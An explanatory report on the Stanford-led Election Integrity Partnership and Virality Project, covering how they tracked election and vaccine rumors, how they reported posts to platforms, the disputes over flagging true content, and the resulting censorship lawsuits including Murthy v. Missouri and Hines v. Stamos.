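# The Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project as models for monitoring AI-generated influence campaigns

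## Why the two projects were set up and who ran them

The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) and the Virality Project were American research consortia that tracked rumors on social media as they spread. The EIP followed claims about voting in the 2020 US election, and the Virality Project followed claims about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), a research group that studied abuse of the internet, led both. In each project, analysts reported some posts to social media companies, which decided for themselves how to respond. Critics called this censorship by proxy, and congressional investigations and lawsuits followed. The two projects are an obvious precedent for monitoring influence campaigns run with AI, although most of what their analysts found was not that kind of campaign.

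### The gap after 2016

Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election led the federal government to treat elections as a security matter. Russian agents had hacked US election infrastructure and, as the Election Integrity Partnership later summarized it, spent the last weeks before the vote trying to discourage Black voters while stirring up right-leaning Americans with talk of a stolen election. The government declared election systems critical infrastructure in January 2017, and in late 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job includes helping to protect them.

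*The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, describes how federal agencies divided election security work in 2020. CISA coordinated on election cybersecurity, the FBI investigated cyber incidents and enforced election law, and the intelligence agencies watched for foreign interference. But no agency had an explicit mandate to monitor and correct false claims about elections. Claims that began inside the country were the hardest to address, because the First Amendment would probably rule out law enforcement action and the intelligence agencies are not allowed to operate domestically.

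More than 10,000 state, county and municipal jurisdictions ran the voting. Each handled its own ballots, counted its own votes and explained its own rules. A county office that found a false post about its polling places had no central body to ask whether the same post was spreading elsewhere. The pandemic made this worse because states rewrote their voting procedures at short notice, sometimes after late court rulings, and voters stuck at home went online to find out the new rules.

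The founders concluded from these facts that there was a job for people outside government. One could also conclude that American law deliberately keeps federal agencies away from domestic political speech, and that a private body working alongside those agencies brings them closer to it than they should be. Much of the later dispute stems from the difference between these two readings.

The gap has not closed, and the cybersecurity help that local officials could count on in 2020 is now in doubt too. NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (June 2026) quoted an election official who had until recently chaired a national cybersecurity partnership for state and local offices, and who described "radio silence" from CISA. The agency replied that it still offers free services on request, but did not say how many jurisdictions had received them during President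 Trump's second term.

### A consortium in a hundred days

The idea for the EIP came from four Stanford students whom SIO had funded to work as volunteer interns at CISA. They took it to SIO's leaders in early summer 2020. The first discussion was on June 23, and the organizers presented the concept to CISA on July 9. The consortium formally began on July 26, 100 days before the election, and its analysts started work in early September.

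Judicial Watch (2023), a conservative legal group, has published Department of Homeland Security (DHS) records that include planning notes with some of the reasoning in shorthand. According to the notes, CISA had limited capabilities to identify and track such stories, and SIO would coordinate the partners. The major goal was to prevent a crisis of confidence in the election. The notes give a foreign example, in which Russia changes few votes or none but claims to have changed many, causing hysteria.

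The extent of the government's role in creating the EIP is disputed. Fox News reported a House Judiciary Committee staff finding that DHS officials helped create it. The EIP disclosed the internships and the July meeting in its final report, so the dispute is over their significance.

SIO had three partners in the EIP. The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, whose founders include the rumor researcher Kate Starbird, contributed methods for tracing how claims spread through very large sets of posts. Graphika is a commercial firm that maps online communities and reports on covert foreign operations. The Digital Forensic Research Lab is part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and specializes in investigations that use public sources. SIO was barely a year old when the partnership began. Its director was Alex Stamos, a former Silicon Valley security executive,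 and Renée DiResta managed its research. Isabella García-Camargo, a graduate student, was the partnership's project manager.

According to the University of Washington, about 120 people took part across the four organizations. Many were students, and Stanford alone hired 38 undergraduate and graduate research assistants as analysts.

Most of the money was philanthropic. Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett Foundation paid for the Stanford Internet Observatory's operations, Newmark and the Omidyar Network supported the University of Washington team's part, and Omidyar also backed Graphika's. In its founding notice, *Announcing the EIP*, the Election Integrity Partnership also thanks the Knight Foundation. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO’s Projects on Social Media* says that no government money went into its study of the 2020 election or into the Virality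 Project. That statement covers only Stanford's funding. *The Long Fuse* also lists federal research grants, from the National Science Foundation among others, as partial support for University of Washington researchers who contributed. In August 2021, the National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team led by the two universities for research on rapid-response methods. Stanford puts its own grant at $748,437 over five years.

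### What the EIP would look at

One of the partnership's first tasks was to decide what it would count as election misinformation. It settled on four categories.

| Category | What it covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural interference | False or misleading information about how or when to vote | A post that sends voters to the polls on the wrong day |
| Participation interference | Content that deters people from voting, including intimidation | A false report of long lines at a polling station |
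| Fraud | Content that encourages people to vote illegally or to destroy ballots | An offer to buy votes |
| Delegitimization of results | Content that undermines the result on the basis of false or misleading claims | An allegation of malfeasance with inaccurate or missing evidence |

The fraud category covered people who urged others to cheat. Analysts put claims that somebody had already cheated under delegitimization. In 2020 there were a great many such claims but very few open calls to cheat, so analysts put only five cases under fraud.

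The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) did not cover comments about a candidate's character or actions, or political misinformation in general. The best-known example is the story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, which platforms restricted shortly before the vote. In an October 2022 statement, the EIP said the story was outside its scope and that it had played no part in how anyone handled it. The EIP also did not regard itself as a fact-checking organization. Its analysts looked first for a ruling from an election official, a news outlet or a professional fact-checker, and found none for more than half of their cases.

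### The Virality Project

In December 2020, the same four partners noticed that tactics from the election were being used in discussions of the new vaccines: stories about what had happened to a friend of a friend, and repeated appearances by a small group of influencers. They formed the Virality Project and brought in the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, part of the nonprofit National Conference on Citizenship, and two groups at New York University, the Center for Social Media and Politics and the Tandon School of Engineering. Analysts monitored social media from February to August 2021.

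The EIP had mainly served election officials, but the Virality Project wrote for people who had to talk to the public about vaccines. According to its report *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022), the project sent 31 weekly briefings to recipients who included 88 public health partners in 34 organizations. Doctors running a pro-vaccine campaign and the California health department used the briefings to write their own posts. The Surgeon General's office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew on them too. The project also reported individual cases to six technology companies.

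The Virality Project also had four categories: vaccine safety, efficacy and necessity, development and distribution, and conspiracy theories. It left out general arguments about lockdowns, masks, false cures and the severity of the virus itself. Its scope was much wider in practice than the EIP's, even though it concerned one set of medical products over a few months. Each EIP category names a kind of harm to an election, and many of the claims can be checked with someone who knows the answer, such as a county clerk who knows when the polls close. Vaccine safety, by contrast, is a topic that covers true statements as well as false ones, and in early 2021 nobody could yet sort all of them. The project relied on doctors to keep it up to date as the medical consensus changed, for instance on the link between mRNA vaccines and rare cases of heart inflammation. By Stanford's own account, the work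 included rumors whose truth nobody could yet determine.

A smaller EIP returned for the 2022 midterm elections, with Stanford and the University of Washington as its main organizers. *ElectionRumors2022*, a 2024 dataset paper, describes a team of 15 undergraduates who watched for rumors in daily shifts over ten weeks.

### Rumors and influence campaigns

Critics and defenders of the two projects often use the same words to mean different things. The EIP used "misinformation" as an umbrella term for false, misleading or exaggerated claims, whatever the intent of the people who spread them. Disinformation is misinformation that someone deliberately creates or spreads to manipulate others. An influence campaign is an organized attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, and its claims may be true or false.

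A rumor can start with a mistake. *New Election, Same Old Story* (Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Detroit. In the early hours after election day in 2020, an eyewitness outside the city's vote-counting center filmed a man unloading a black case from a van and remarked that it looked like a lockbox for ballots. The case held a television crew's camera equipment, but by the time reporters had established this, the video had set off a rumor that fake ballots were arriving in the night. A crowd gathered and pounded on the windows. Security staff covered the glass to protect the poll workers, and people who believed the rumor took this as further evidence of a cover-up.

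That same fall, members of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, received threatening emails that claimed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, on behalf of President Trump. A related video appeared to show Proud Boys hackers faking mail-in ballots. The NAACP passed the matter to the EIP, whose analysts worked out that the system under attack in the video was a virtual machine hosted in Moldova, not an election system. They sent their analysis to CISA, which forwarded it to the FBI. Soon afterward, the Trump administration announced that the campaign came from Iran, and prosecutors later indicted two Iranians.

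Answering the Detroit rumor required finding out what was in the case. The important lie in the emails was about who sent them, and checking facts about ballots would not have exposed it. Investigators had to identify the sender, which takes different evidence, such as servers, account histories, and signs of coordination. It also raises different questions about rights, because an American who misreads a video has a claim to be heard that a foreign agency posing as the Proud Boys does not.

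Real cases are often less clear-cut. Prominent people with their own aims took honest mistakes, like the one in Detroit, and worked them into a larger story. The Election Integrity Partnership called the whole stolen-election narrative a participatory disinformation campaign that included the president, his family, right-wing media and many followers who did not know they were part of it. But the narrative's leading promoters spoke under their own names, so they were not acting covertly.

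The planners had worried about a Russian boast, but both projects dealt mostly with open domestic speech. Fewer than 1 percent of the EIP's 639 in-scope cases had any element of foreign interference. The Virality Project followed covert operations by Russian, Chinese and Iranian actors, and judged that foreign actors reached far fewer people than domestic ones. These findings show what the analysts spent their time on, but they are a weak measure of covert activity, because analysts would have counted a well-hidden foreign campaign as ordinary Americans talking.

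### Government ties, informal structure and breadth

This changed how people saw arrangements that had looked sensible in July 2020, including the EIP's ties to government. Election officials sent reports of false posts to the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a network that gave members "visibility into patterns of activity across the country," according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. The nonprofit that ran the network also passed those reports to the EIP, where they accounted for 16 percent of cases. The EIP maintains that CISA itself never sent it examples of misinformation, that it never reported posts to companies on CISA's behalf, and that lawyers in the Trump administration had approved the relationship. However, emails in the Washington Examiner's *DHS recommended State Department contact 2020 election ‘censorship’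 group* show a State Department employee thanking the organizers for letting him take part as an analyst. Starbird told the paper that the Washington team had not been in touch with DHS or CISA that fall. The Virality Project wrote openly of its strong ties with the Surgeon General's office and the CDC.

The planners saw some of the danger. According to the notes from Judicial Watch, CISA could not monitor individuals' accounts and was to stay out of discussions about "U.S. persons." These limits would have been hard to follow because almost all the posts in the caseload were by Americans.

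The EIP never became a legal entity and instead relied on good-faith agreements among people who had worked together for years. According to the planning notes, mutual trust was key, and nobody wanted to need nondisclosure agreements or "legal red tape." With 100 days to go before the election, this was probably the only way to start on time. It also meant that no single body could sign a contract, hire a lawyer or answer a subpoena for the partnership, so each member would have to do so for itself. The same notes call email lists bad because of public records requirements, which looks bad in hindsight. In *The Long Fuse*, the partners conceded that future efforts should consider more formal arrangements.

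The breadth of what the projects monitored is the least visible of these choices and perhaps the most consequential. A post with the wrong election date is easy to act on, and hardly anyone defends it. But 72 percent of the EIP's cases fell under delegitimization, where one sentence can contain both a false claim about a ballot box and a citizen's distrust of the result. The Virality Project went further, and its search terms for vaccine distribution came to include "medical freedom." Fact-checking can't settle whether the state should require a vaccine, because that is a political question.

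## How rumors were found, judged and reported to platforms

Before a post within the EIP's scope went to a social media company, someone opened a ticket for it in Jira, project-management software that many IT departments use to handle help requests. One ticket could cover a single post, a story circulating in several versions, or hundreds of links. Analysts recorded their findings there, and election officials and platform staff with access could reply.

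### Where the tickets came from

Each analyst followed one state or interest group throughout the project and filed a ticket for anything that looked like election misinformation. Outsiders could also send tips, and an email to the tip line created a ticket automatically. By the Election Integrity Partnership's count, 79 percent of tickets began in-house. Most of the others came through the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that ran the election officials' network.

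Officials often reported things that hardly anyone would defend. Their tips accounted for half of the tickets on fake official accounts and four of the nine on phishing. In one case, Arizona voters received an email that posed as a message from the federal Election Assistance Commission. It led to a copy of the state's voting website, which asked for their Social Security and driver's license numbers.

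The few remaining tickets came from a group that included the NAACP, the State Department's Global Engagement Center and the Democratic National Committee. The EIP's published list names no Republican counterpart to the Democratic committee. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, writes that the organizers invited both parties to send tips. But a body that judges claims about a partisan contest has a problem if only one party sends them. A Poynter fact-check (2022) noted that the EIP also listed CISA as an outside stakeholder, though being listed does not show that CISA submitted anything.

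### Three tiers of review

Tier 1 analysts, who handled detection, archived each post, decided whether it was in scope and looked for an existing fact-check. They rated the ticket's severity as high, medium or low, based on how risky the content was and how far it had spread. If a picture looked out of place, they ran a reverse image search to find where it had first appeared.

The outside fact-checks, which they found for about 42 percent of in-scope tickets, were often social media posts from official government accounts. The other tickets included rumors too small for fact-checkers to bother with and claims that nobody could easily check, such as a whistleblower's unconfirmed story. (The EIP's breakdown does not fit this total. It gives 34 percent for the most widely shared tickets and lower figures for the rest, which cannot average out to 42.)

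Senior analysts from the four partners handled Tier 2, assessment. They traced a claim to its probable origin, followed its spread, and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement. Managers handled Tier 3, mitigation. They could alert a platform, ask an election official whether the claim was true, keep monitoring it, assign a blog post, or close the ticket.

Staff worked in four-hour shifts of five to 20 people, with one manager on call and about three Tier 1 analysts for each Tier 2 analyst. For most of the nine weeks, shifts covered 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Pacific time. Coverage rose to between 16 and 20 hours a day around the election.

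The partnership added a platform to a ticket only if the content seemed to break that platform's published policy. It was not supposed to report posts to a company if they were in scope but broke none of the company's rules. To apply this test, researchers compared the election policies of 15 platforms and updated the comparison six times between September and late October, because the companies kept changing their rules.

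Judging content by the platforms' rules kept analysts from applying their own opinions, at least on paper. But the test was only as narrow as those rules, and the EIP helped shape them. Its final report lists stronger platform standards among its achievements. A critic could fairly object that the partnership lobbied for rules and then reported people for breaking them.

Sources disagree about whether the EIP recommended action to the platforms. The Stanford Internet Observatory says the EIP told companies when posts violated their policies but never recommended what to do about them. The Federalist (2023), a conservative outlet that says the EIP targeted two of its staff, quotes a House Republican report as saying that tickets went out "with specific recommendations." The newsletter Racket News, in *The Tragic Victimhood of "Disinformation Experts"*, gives an example: "We recommend that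 these posts be removed immediately." If that quotation is accurate, the Observatory's denial is too sweeping. The companies could ignore a recommendation as easily as a flag, but telling a company that a post may break its rules differs from telling it to take the post down. The House Judiciary Committee has since published the ticket data.

### One ticket from start to finish

On October 13, 2020, a civil society group reported a Facebook post with advice about marks on ballots through the tip portal. The post was well-intentioned but misleading, because in some states a mark simply shows that officials need to follow up. A local elections board had already responded, but people were still copying the message across Facebook.

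A Tier 1 analyst worked through a standard list of questions, archived the post and found identical text from other users and on other platforms. The analyst passed the ticket to Tier 2, where a senior analyst tagged Facebook and Twitter so each could check the post against its policies. A manager then added the Center for Internet Security, since the message could confuse voters in many places and local officials would want to know. The ticket went into a monitoring queue. Once both companies had replied, a Tier 1 analyst closed it as resolved.

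In this case the platforms heard about the post before the manager stepped in, so management sign-off was less of a requirement than the three-tier diagram suggests. "Resolved" meant only that the companies had answered. The EIP's account does not report whether either company took any action, or what happened to the copies.

Working post by post made the first review quick but larger stories hard to follow, because a story could fade for weeks and then resurface in many places at once. Analysts had to link related tickets by hand, which would be even harder if AI software reworded every copy.

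### What the platforms did

The partnership logged 269 tickets between September 3 and November 1, and another 240 from November 2 to 4. Of the 639 in-scope tickets, 363 tagged at least one outside organization, which could be a platform, an election officials' group or a nonprofit.

The four companies tagged most often usually replied:

| Company | Tickets that tagged it | Tickets it answered | Response rate |
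|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 220 | 185 | 84% |
| Facebook | 158 | 120 | 76% |
| Google | 46 | 41 | 89% |
| TikTok | 40 | 36 | 90% |

An answer meant that the company confirmed it was looking into the ticket. To find out how platforms then responded, researchers ran a program on December 7, 2020, that visited 4,832 links from the tickets and recorded what an American user would see. Platforms had labeled 21 percent, removed 13 percent, put 1 percent behind a warning that readers had to click past, and taken no visible action on the other 65 percent. TikTok had the highest rate of action, with 64 percent of its links removed.

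These figures are rough. The program counted a post as removed even if its author had deleted it, and it could not detect whether a platform had shown a post to fewer people without saying so. The denominator is also unclear, because the EIP describes the 35 percent as a share of the links it reported to platforms but elsewhere counts 4,784 unique links across all 639 tickets, including tickets it never asked a platform to review.

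Platforms were most likely to act on premature claims of victory, doing so about 45 percent of the time, but they were most likely to remove phishing and fake official accounts. DiResta writes that the removed content was almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. That is hard to reconcile with the EIP's own data, in which about half of the links with unfounded claims about rejected ballots had also disappeared.

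### The count of 22 million tweets

The EIP's best-known number, 21,897,364, counts tweets connected with selected incidents, not tweets flagged or removed. From August to December 2020, its researchers collected 859 million tweets that contained general election terms such as "vote" and "ballots," names of contested places, or hashtags that emerged during the collection. After live monitoring ended, they chose 153 incidents that had spread widely or seemed especially important, then searched the collection for every tweet connected with them.

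About 5.9 million of these were tweets recorded in tickets and their retweets, quote tweets and replies. Another 1.1 million contained a link from a ticket. The remaining 14.9 million, about two-thirds of the total, came from keyword searches. Nearly a third of all the tweets concerned one story, that Dominion voting machines had switched votes to Joe Biden.

The EIP's count of 22 million tweets includes tweets from people who were arguing against the rumors. The false claim that someone was smuggling ballots pre-filled in China into the United States spread more on the left than on the right because left-leaning users were debunking it. According to DiResta, the idea that the EIP got 22 million tweets censored came from Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official who began writing about the project in late 2022.

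According to SIO, analysts identified 2,890 tweets as possible violations. That is an accurate count of the tweets the EIP singled out, but it understates how many people a flag could affect, because if Twitter deleted a tweet that thousands of people had shared, their retweets disappeared too.

### How the Virality Project differed

The Virality Project also used Jira and two levels of analysts, but reporting to platforms was a smaller part of its work. Teams called "pods" each watched a type of community, such as wellness influencers, left-leaning media or Spanish and Chinese speakers. A manager reviewed each ticket to decide whether senior analysts should look at it, and again before it went to anyone outside the project. According to the Virality Project, analysts opened 911 tickets and referred 174 to platforms, or 19 percent. The EIP had tagged Twitter alone in 34 percent of its tickets.

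The project's main product was a weekly briefing, which described the stories that were spreading, gave engagement figures and explained why a story might matter. Many of these stories were not false. In July 2021, for example, federal regulators warned that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine could raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The Virality Project (2021) expected opponents of vaccination to use the news and advised officials to explain the warning "thoughtfully, honestly, and quickly."

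Other stories were harder to classify. In June, Representative Thomas Massie cited a Cleveland Clinic study to argue that people who had already had COVID-19 did not need the vaccine. The Virality Project (2021) presented this as contrary to CDC guidance. But it also said that officials had given little information on why vaccination would help that group, and it urged experts to discuss the uncertainty openly. In the same briefing, the project was less careful about a college student's death. It stated in a heading that the cause was unrelated to vaccination, but its conclusions mentioned a lack of underlying data and the need for evidence from experts.

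Doctors have good reason to want briefings that include true stories and open questions, because a patient worried about a real side effect needs a better answer than a fact-check. But the same material is much more troublesome on a list sent to a company that can remove it.

### The dispute over true content

On March 17, 2021, a student researcher on the Virality Project emailed Twitter to ask which kinds of content it wanted to hear about. One option was "true content which might promote vaccine hesitancy," including viral posts by hesitant people and stories of real side effects. The researcher wrote that such content was not clearly misinformation but might be exaggerated or misleading.

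Two years later, the journalist Matt Taibbi published part of the email in the Twitter Files, a series based on internal company documents. Reason (2023) reported that the researchers had encouraged Twitter to expand its misinformation policies to cover true reports of side effects, criticism of vaccine passports and discussion of legitimate research.

SIO replied that it had never asked platforms to remove content about vaccine side effects and had only asked which categories interested them. DiResta (2026) has since published the full text of the email in *Virality Project — March 17, 2021 Email Exchange with Twitter*, and it supports this reading. The email contains no request to remove anything, and ordinary misinformation is the only category it marks as already going to Twitter. Twitter answered the next day, asking for posts by "known repeat offenders" and notable content from other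 platforms. It did not take up the offer of true content.

However, the full text does not clear up everything. The EIP's rule was to contact a platform only about apparent violations, but its successor offered to pass along posts it described as true. Its example for repeat offenders was a post in which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that 4,000 adverse reactions had been reported to the CDC in a week. A number like that can be an accurate count of unverified reports and still mislead people. Twitter chose that category and also asked to keep following campaigns against vaccine passports, which are a political matter.

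A better example for the critics is a tweet by Martin Kulldorff, then a professor of medicine at Harvard. On March 15, 2021, he wrote that the vaccines were important for older, high-risk people and those who cared for them, but that children and people who had already been naturally infected did not need them. Gutentag and Lowenthal (2023), in *Stanford Group Helped US Government Censor Covid Dissidents*, report that the Virality Project told Twitter the tweet "directly contradicts CDC's advice." Twitter then labeled it misleading and temporarily suspended Kulldorff.

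The tweet gave a medical opinion about who should be vaccinated, and the stated objection was that it disagreed with a government agency. SIO's denial concerned side effects, so it does not cover this case. Three months later, the project's own briefing described part of the same question as a source of real uncertainty. Gutentag and Lowenthal picked the case as an especially bad one, so it is weak evidence about the typical ticket. Still, a body that wants to avoid a repeat could cover true stories and expert disagreements in its public briefings and leave them out of its reports to platforms.

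### Did it make a difference?

When a platform acted after a flag, the flag was not necessarily the reason, because platforms had their own moderators and software and other people were also reporting posts. DiResta, citing the court ruling that dismissed the suit against the projects, mentions a ticket about a post that Facebook had labeled hours before the EIP flagged it. The December 2020 check recorded only the state of each link on one day and had no comparison group of similar posts that nobody had flagged.

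Some flags probably changed what platforms did. Gutentag and Lowenthal quote replies from companies to the Virality Project such as "Thanks for flagging this. We have actioned the content." But a few replies cannot show how often a flag changed the outcome. A new project could measure this by withholding a random sample of its low-severity flags and comparing what happened to the reported and unreported content. It would also need to record the time of each flag and each platform action.

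It is even less clear whether any of this changed what people believed. The EIP found that a series of corrections seemed to slow a false claim about rejected ballots in Georgia. A fact-check of a similar claim in Florida came more than a day late and had no visible effect. Labels and removals sometimes backfired, because people took them as evidence that the platforms were hiding the truth.

The Virality Project measured engagement (likes, shares, comments and views). Weekly engagement with the content it tracked averaged 6.7 million and fell over time, but it varied too much for the decline to be statistically significant. Engagement driven by well-known repeat spreaders dropped in the second half of the project, which its researchers attributed mainly to platforms acting against certain accounts. The researchers could not show that doctors' posts based on the briefings led anyone to get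 vaccinated.

In the 2022 study *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Joseph Bak-Coleman, who had worked on the EIP, and colleagues modeled how false claims spread, borrowing from research on infectious disease. They applied the model to 10.5 million tweets from the 2020 election and simulated measures such as removing posts, slowing their spread, prompting users to think before sharing and banning repeat offenders. In the simulations, a combination of moderate measures could reduce the spread substantially, while any single measure was unlikely to do much by itself.

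That is a reason to doubt that flagging posts would have been enough without other measures. But the study did not test whether flags from outside researchers worked, and its results depend on assumptions about how strongly each measure would affect sharing. It also covered only Twitter in 2020, so it could not show whether people would have taken the same rumors to other sites. It counted tweets and did not measure what people believed or whether they voted.

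## The censorship charge in Congress and the courts

The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not stop a university from complaining about a post or a social media company from deleting one. But officials may not have private parties suppress speech for them, and critics say officials did this through the EIP and the Virality Project.

Critics can base much of the censorship charge on the founders' own account. The founders took an idea from student interns at CISA and set out to do what federal agencies lacked the authority to do. They took in reports from a network of election officials that CISA helped to fund, and sent complaints about Americans' posts to companies that Congress could regulate. Even without a government order, a company that knew how close the researchers were to the government might have treated a message from Stanford as more than a tip from the public.

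The projects' work would count as unconstitutional censorship only if officials directed the researchers or worked so closely with them that the law treats them as one operation. Companies must also have removed posts because of government pressure and not simply under their own rules. Critics gathered much evidence of ties between officials and researchers but far less about why a company removed any particular post, and that weakness decided the court cases.

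### The evidence and the replies

Judge Terry Doughty, who heard the main lawsuits in Louisiana, found in 2023 that some of the interns had worked for CISA and the EIP at the same time. The researchers reply that they disclosed the internships themselves and that CISA never directed their work. A few shared interns do not prove that the agency controlled anything, but their dual roles make it hard to tell which organization a student was acting for when sending a given report. A new body could avoid this problem by banning dual roles.

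Until mid-2022, CISA forwarded some election officials' reports to the platforms itself, a practice known as "switchboarding." Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2024) noted in *Murthy v. Missouri* that CISA typically told the platforms it would neither reward nor punish them for their response. Other reports reached the EIP through the Center for Internet Security, or CIS, which Taibbi confused with CISA before correcting the mistake. The correction only partly helps the researchers, because the people who wrote the reports were mostly state and local officials, whom the First Amendment also binds. A better defense is that the researchers assessed each tip themselves and left the decision to the platform.

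The Twitter Files, which began in December 2022, documented regular contact among Twitter staff, federal officials and outside researchers. Apart from the disputes over true vaccine stories and the 22 million tweets, critics took the amount of contact itself as a sign of a joint operation. DiResta accuses Taibbi of cutting emails in half to mislead readers. The documents are good evidence of contact but weaker evidence of coercion by the researchers, who had no power to punish a company that ignored them.

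The House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published their report on the projects in November 2023. Its most damaging document was a July 2020 email in which Graham Brookie, who ran the Atlantic Council's research lab, wrote that the partners had set up the EIP "at the request of DHS/CISA." The Stanford team denies that the government founded or controlled the partnership. Both accounts could be partly true, since the students who proposed the project were working at CISA, but the email makes it hard to describe the agency as a bystander.

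The committee also published the tickets, which is useful to both sides. DiResta writes that they contain no demands from the government. Still, the committee's report is more an argument than an impartial finding, because one party's staff wrote it and chose which documents to stress, and no judge tested their conclusions.

### Coercion, persuasion and standing

Officials may try to persuade companies, so a health official can call a post false and ask a company to remove it, as long as the company is free to refuse. In the main case, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana and neighboring states, treated a company's decision as the government's own in two situations. One was coercion, in which an official hints that the company will be punished if it refuses. The other was "significant encouragement," in which officials take active, meaningful control of the decision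 by entangling themselves in how the company makes it or by helping to carry it out.

The evidence in that case covered this whole range. CISA's messages came with a promise not to retaliate, while a White House official unhappy with Facebook wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." That sentence contains no explicit threat, but a company facing possible antitrust legislation could easily have read one into it.

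Before a federal court can decide which side of the line such a message falls on, a plaintiff must have standing to sue, which requires an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that the court can remedy. Traceability is the difficult part when a platform stands between the plaintiff and the defendant. Users whose posts disappear normally see only the company's notice, not who complained, and the company may have been about to act anyway.

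### Missouri v. Biden

Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022. Three doctors, the health activist Jill Hines, and Jim Hoft, who owns the right-wing news site The Gateway Pundit, later joined the suit as plaintiffs. The states' lawyers questioned officials under oath, including Anthony Fauci and CISA's Brian Scully. The Missouri Attorney General's Office says the states' request for an injunction cited more than 1,400 facts.

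Doughty granted the preliminary injunction on July 4, 2023, writing that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history." His order in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023) barred officials from urging platforms in any way to remove protected speech. One clause barred them from collaborating, coordinating or "switchboarding" with the EIP, the Virality Project or SIO for that purpose, although none of the three was a defendant. Doughty's opinion attributed to DiResta a statement that the EIP was designed to "get around" First Amendment questions. DiResta says Doughty made the quotation up.

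The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order that fall. It dropped the clause about the researchers, who were not parties to the case and might have speech rights of their own. The order still barred the government from coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to suppress protected speech. The judges found that White House officials had probably done both, while CISA had encouraged platforms but not coerced them. The Supreme Court put the narrowed order on hold and took up the case, now called *Murthy v. Missouri*.

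On June 26, 2024, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek the injunction. Barrett, writing for the majority, objected that the lower courts had treated the officials, the platforms and the plaintiffs each as a single group. To have standing, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it.

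The timing weakened the plaintiffs' case, because platforms had been restricting similar posts before the officials got involved. Facebook, for example, announced tougher COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House staff began communicating with it. On several occasions, platforms told White House officials that content the officials had flagged broke no rules. Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly erroneous.

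Because the plaintiffs wanted to stop future conduct, they also had to show a substantial risk that it would happen to them again. Hines came closest to linking past restrictions to the government, but even she could not show this risk, because the government's intense contact with the platforms in 2021 had mostly subsided by the time she sued. An injunction would probably have changed little anyway, since the platforms could keep enforcing their policies whether or not government pressure had shaped them.

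Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. They disagreed with the majority about standing and went on to the First Amendment question. According to National Review's summary of the dissent, they found that at least one plaintiff, Hines, was entitled to relief. Alito argued that White House officials had coerced Facebook, which had strong reasons to keep the government happy, and warned that officials would learn from the ruling to apply pressure more subtly. The dissent was mainly about the White House, so it offers much less support for the charge against the university researchers.

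Both sides have overstated the ruling. Barrett accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions. She expressed no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for coercion or whether any official had broken the law. The Court thus threw out the only appellate ruling against the officials without clearing them. Alito's worry has some merit, because people will rarely be able to trace pressure that officials and companies keep secret.

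### A settlement with a friendly government

The case went back to Louisiana, and the Trump administration took over the defense in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump issued an order condemning what he called federal censorship under Joe Biden. His Justice Department settled with the plaintiffs in March 2026.

The resulting consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce, covers the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and CISA. They may not threaten companies with punishment to get protected speech removed or demoted, and they may not direct or veto moderation decisions. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry, *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, lists the five platforms covered as Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. The ban protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and lasts ten years, although the entry calls it permanent.

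The decree is not a finding that the Biden administration coerced anyone. By 2026 the government agreed with the plaintiffs, so neither side had much reason to contest the facts. The decree is also narrower than the 2023 injunction. Officials may still say that a post is wrong and give companies information to use as they wish. CISA's old practice of forwarding reports with a promise not to retaliate seems to fall within that exception. The decree does not prevent private researchers from flagging posts.

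### The suit against the researchers

Hines and Hoft had meanwhile sued the researchers directly. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed *Hines v. Stamos* for them on May 2, 2023, as a class action. The defendants included Stanford, Stamos, DiResta, Starbird, Graphika and the Atlantic Council. The complaint called the two projects "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history."

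This suit tested the charge more directly than *Murthy*. It sought damages for past events, so the plaintiffs had to trace at least one past restriction to the defendants but did not have to predict what officials or platforms would do next. In December 2024, Doughty let them demand documents and testimony about whether his court could hear the case, and America First Legal declared victory.

Hines appeared in only one ticket. On September 8, 2020, the Democratic National Committee sent the EIP a list of more than 200 webpages and posts, including a post in which Hines urged followers to lobby their representatives to end the COVID-19 public health emergency. An analyst looked at her pages, found nothing about the election, and marked them out of scope.

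The next day, Facebook removed a different post by Hines, which linked to an article titled *Masks Don't Work*, and limited the reach of her page. Her lawyers argued that the timing could not be a coincidence. But they found no message about her from the EIP to Facebook, and Facebook had taken no action against the post on the Democrats' list. The company cited its own rules on false news and inauthentic behavior. It had labeled about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content in April 2020, before the EIP existed.

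The ticket is a good argument for the scope rule, which kept the EIP from passing on a party's complaint about ordinary political speech, but also for refusing such lists from parties altogether.

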